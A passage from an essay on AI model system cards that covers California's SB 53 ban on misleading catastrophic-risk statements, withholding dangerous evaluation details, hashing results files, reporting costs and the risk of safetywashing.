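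California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, applies more directly to system cards. It requires developers of *frontier models*, which are trained with very large amounts of computing power, to publish a report with each new model. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage.

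The law also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Most of the known errors in system cards would not break this law. The wrong DeepSearchQA difference, for example, is hardly material to catastrophic risk, and an honest mistake would probably be exempt. Reporting that a model failed 1% of sabotage tests when it failed 10% could break the law, particularly if the company knew the figure was wrong.

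A ban on false statements may lead companies to publish fewer numbers. A prosecutor can compare "18 of 1,200" with the logs but could hardly prove that "rarely" was false, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to remove the number. Vague statements can still be misleading, so the ban gives some protection, but a duty to publish counts would be a better remedy. The good-faith exemption would already protect companies that made honest mistakes in the counts.

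### Secrecy, cost and box-ticking

Some details of safety tests are dangerous to publish. A good answer to a question about modifying a pathogen could help someone modify one, and published questions can end up in the training data of later models. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave out such details, show them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

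Counts rarely need to be kept secret. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 disclosed that a private test of bioweapons knowledge had 33 questions. Knowing that number wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, but it would let a reader rule out most incorrect scores, because each question is worth about three percentage points.

The value of a third-party statement depends on what the third party could access. "An independent expert reviewed our results" could mean that someone read the summary. A more useful statement would be "We recounted the 14 percentages in section 7 from the logs of the released model, and 13 matched." Staufer and colleagues' scores suggest that readers seldom get this kind of detail. The 20 reports averaged 0.35 out of 2 for describing the evaluators' access and 0.15 for describing how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

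A developer can also publish a *hash* of a private results file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. An inspector who later receives the file can recompute the hash to check that the file is the same. This makes it much harder to change the results without being noticed, but it doesn't show that they are correct.

It is more reasonable to object to the cost of some rules than others. Extra runs of a long agent test can be expensive, and so can a human comparison group, but reporting that there was only one run adds no expense. McCaslin and colleagues found that many of their criteria could be met in a few sentences, and they supply a three-page template. Long forms are still a burden to fill in by hand, and Reuel and colleagues point out that developers have mostly not adopted them. It is better to have the program that draws the charts also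 save a table of counts, settings and version names. Staff could set this up once and reuse it for every card.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies will follow the reporting rules without making their models any safer, a practice known as *safetywashing*. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns against lists of metrics with little practical value. Reuel and colleagues accept that developers could present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, when it shows only complete documentation. STREAM has the same weakness by design, since a badly flawed test can get full marks if the developer describes it fully.

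Reporting fields that constrain each other are harder to fill with vague claims. A developer can write "we used rigorous methods" about any test, but to hide a false count, they must make it agree with the percentage, the number of runs, the interval and the data file. A developer could still invent a consistent set of numbers, but that takes more effort than writing a vague sentence and leaves clearer evidence of intent.

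Readers can also check a model card by picking 20 numbers at random from the parts that support its safety conclusions and trying to recompute each one from the card and its data files. If they can recompute only three, the safety case is mostly uncheckable, even if every box on the form is completed.
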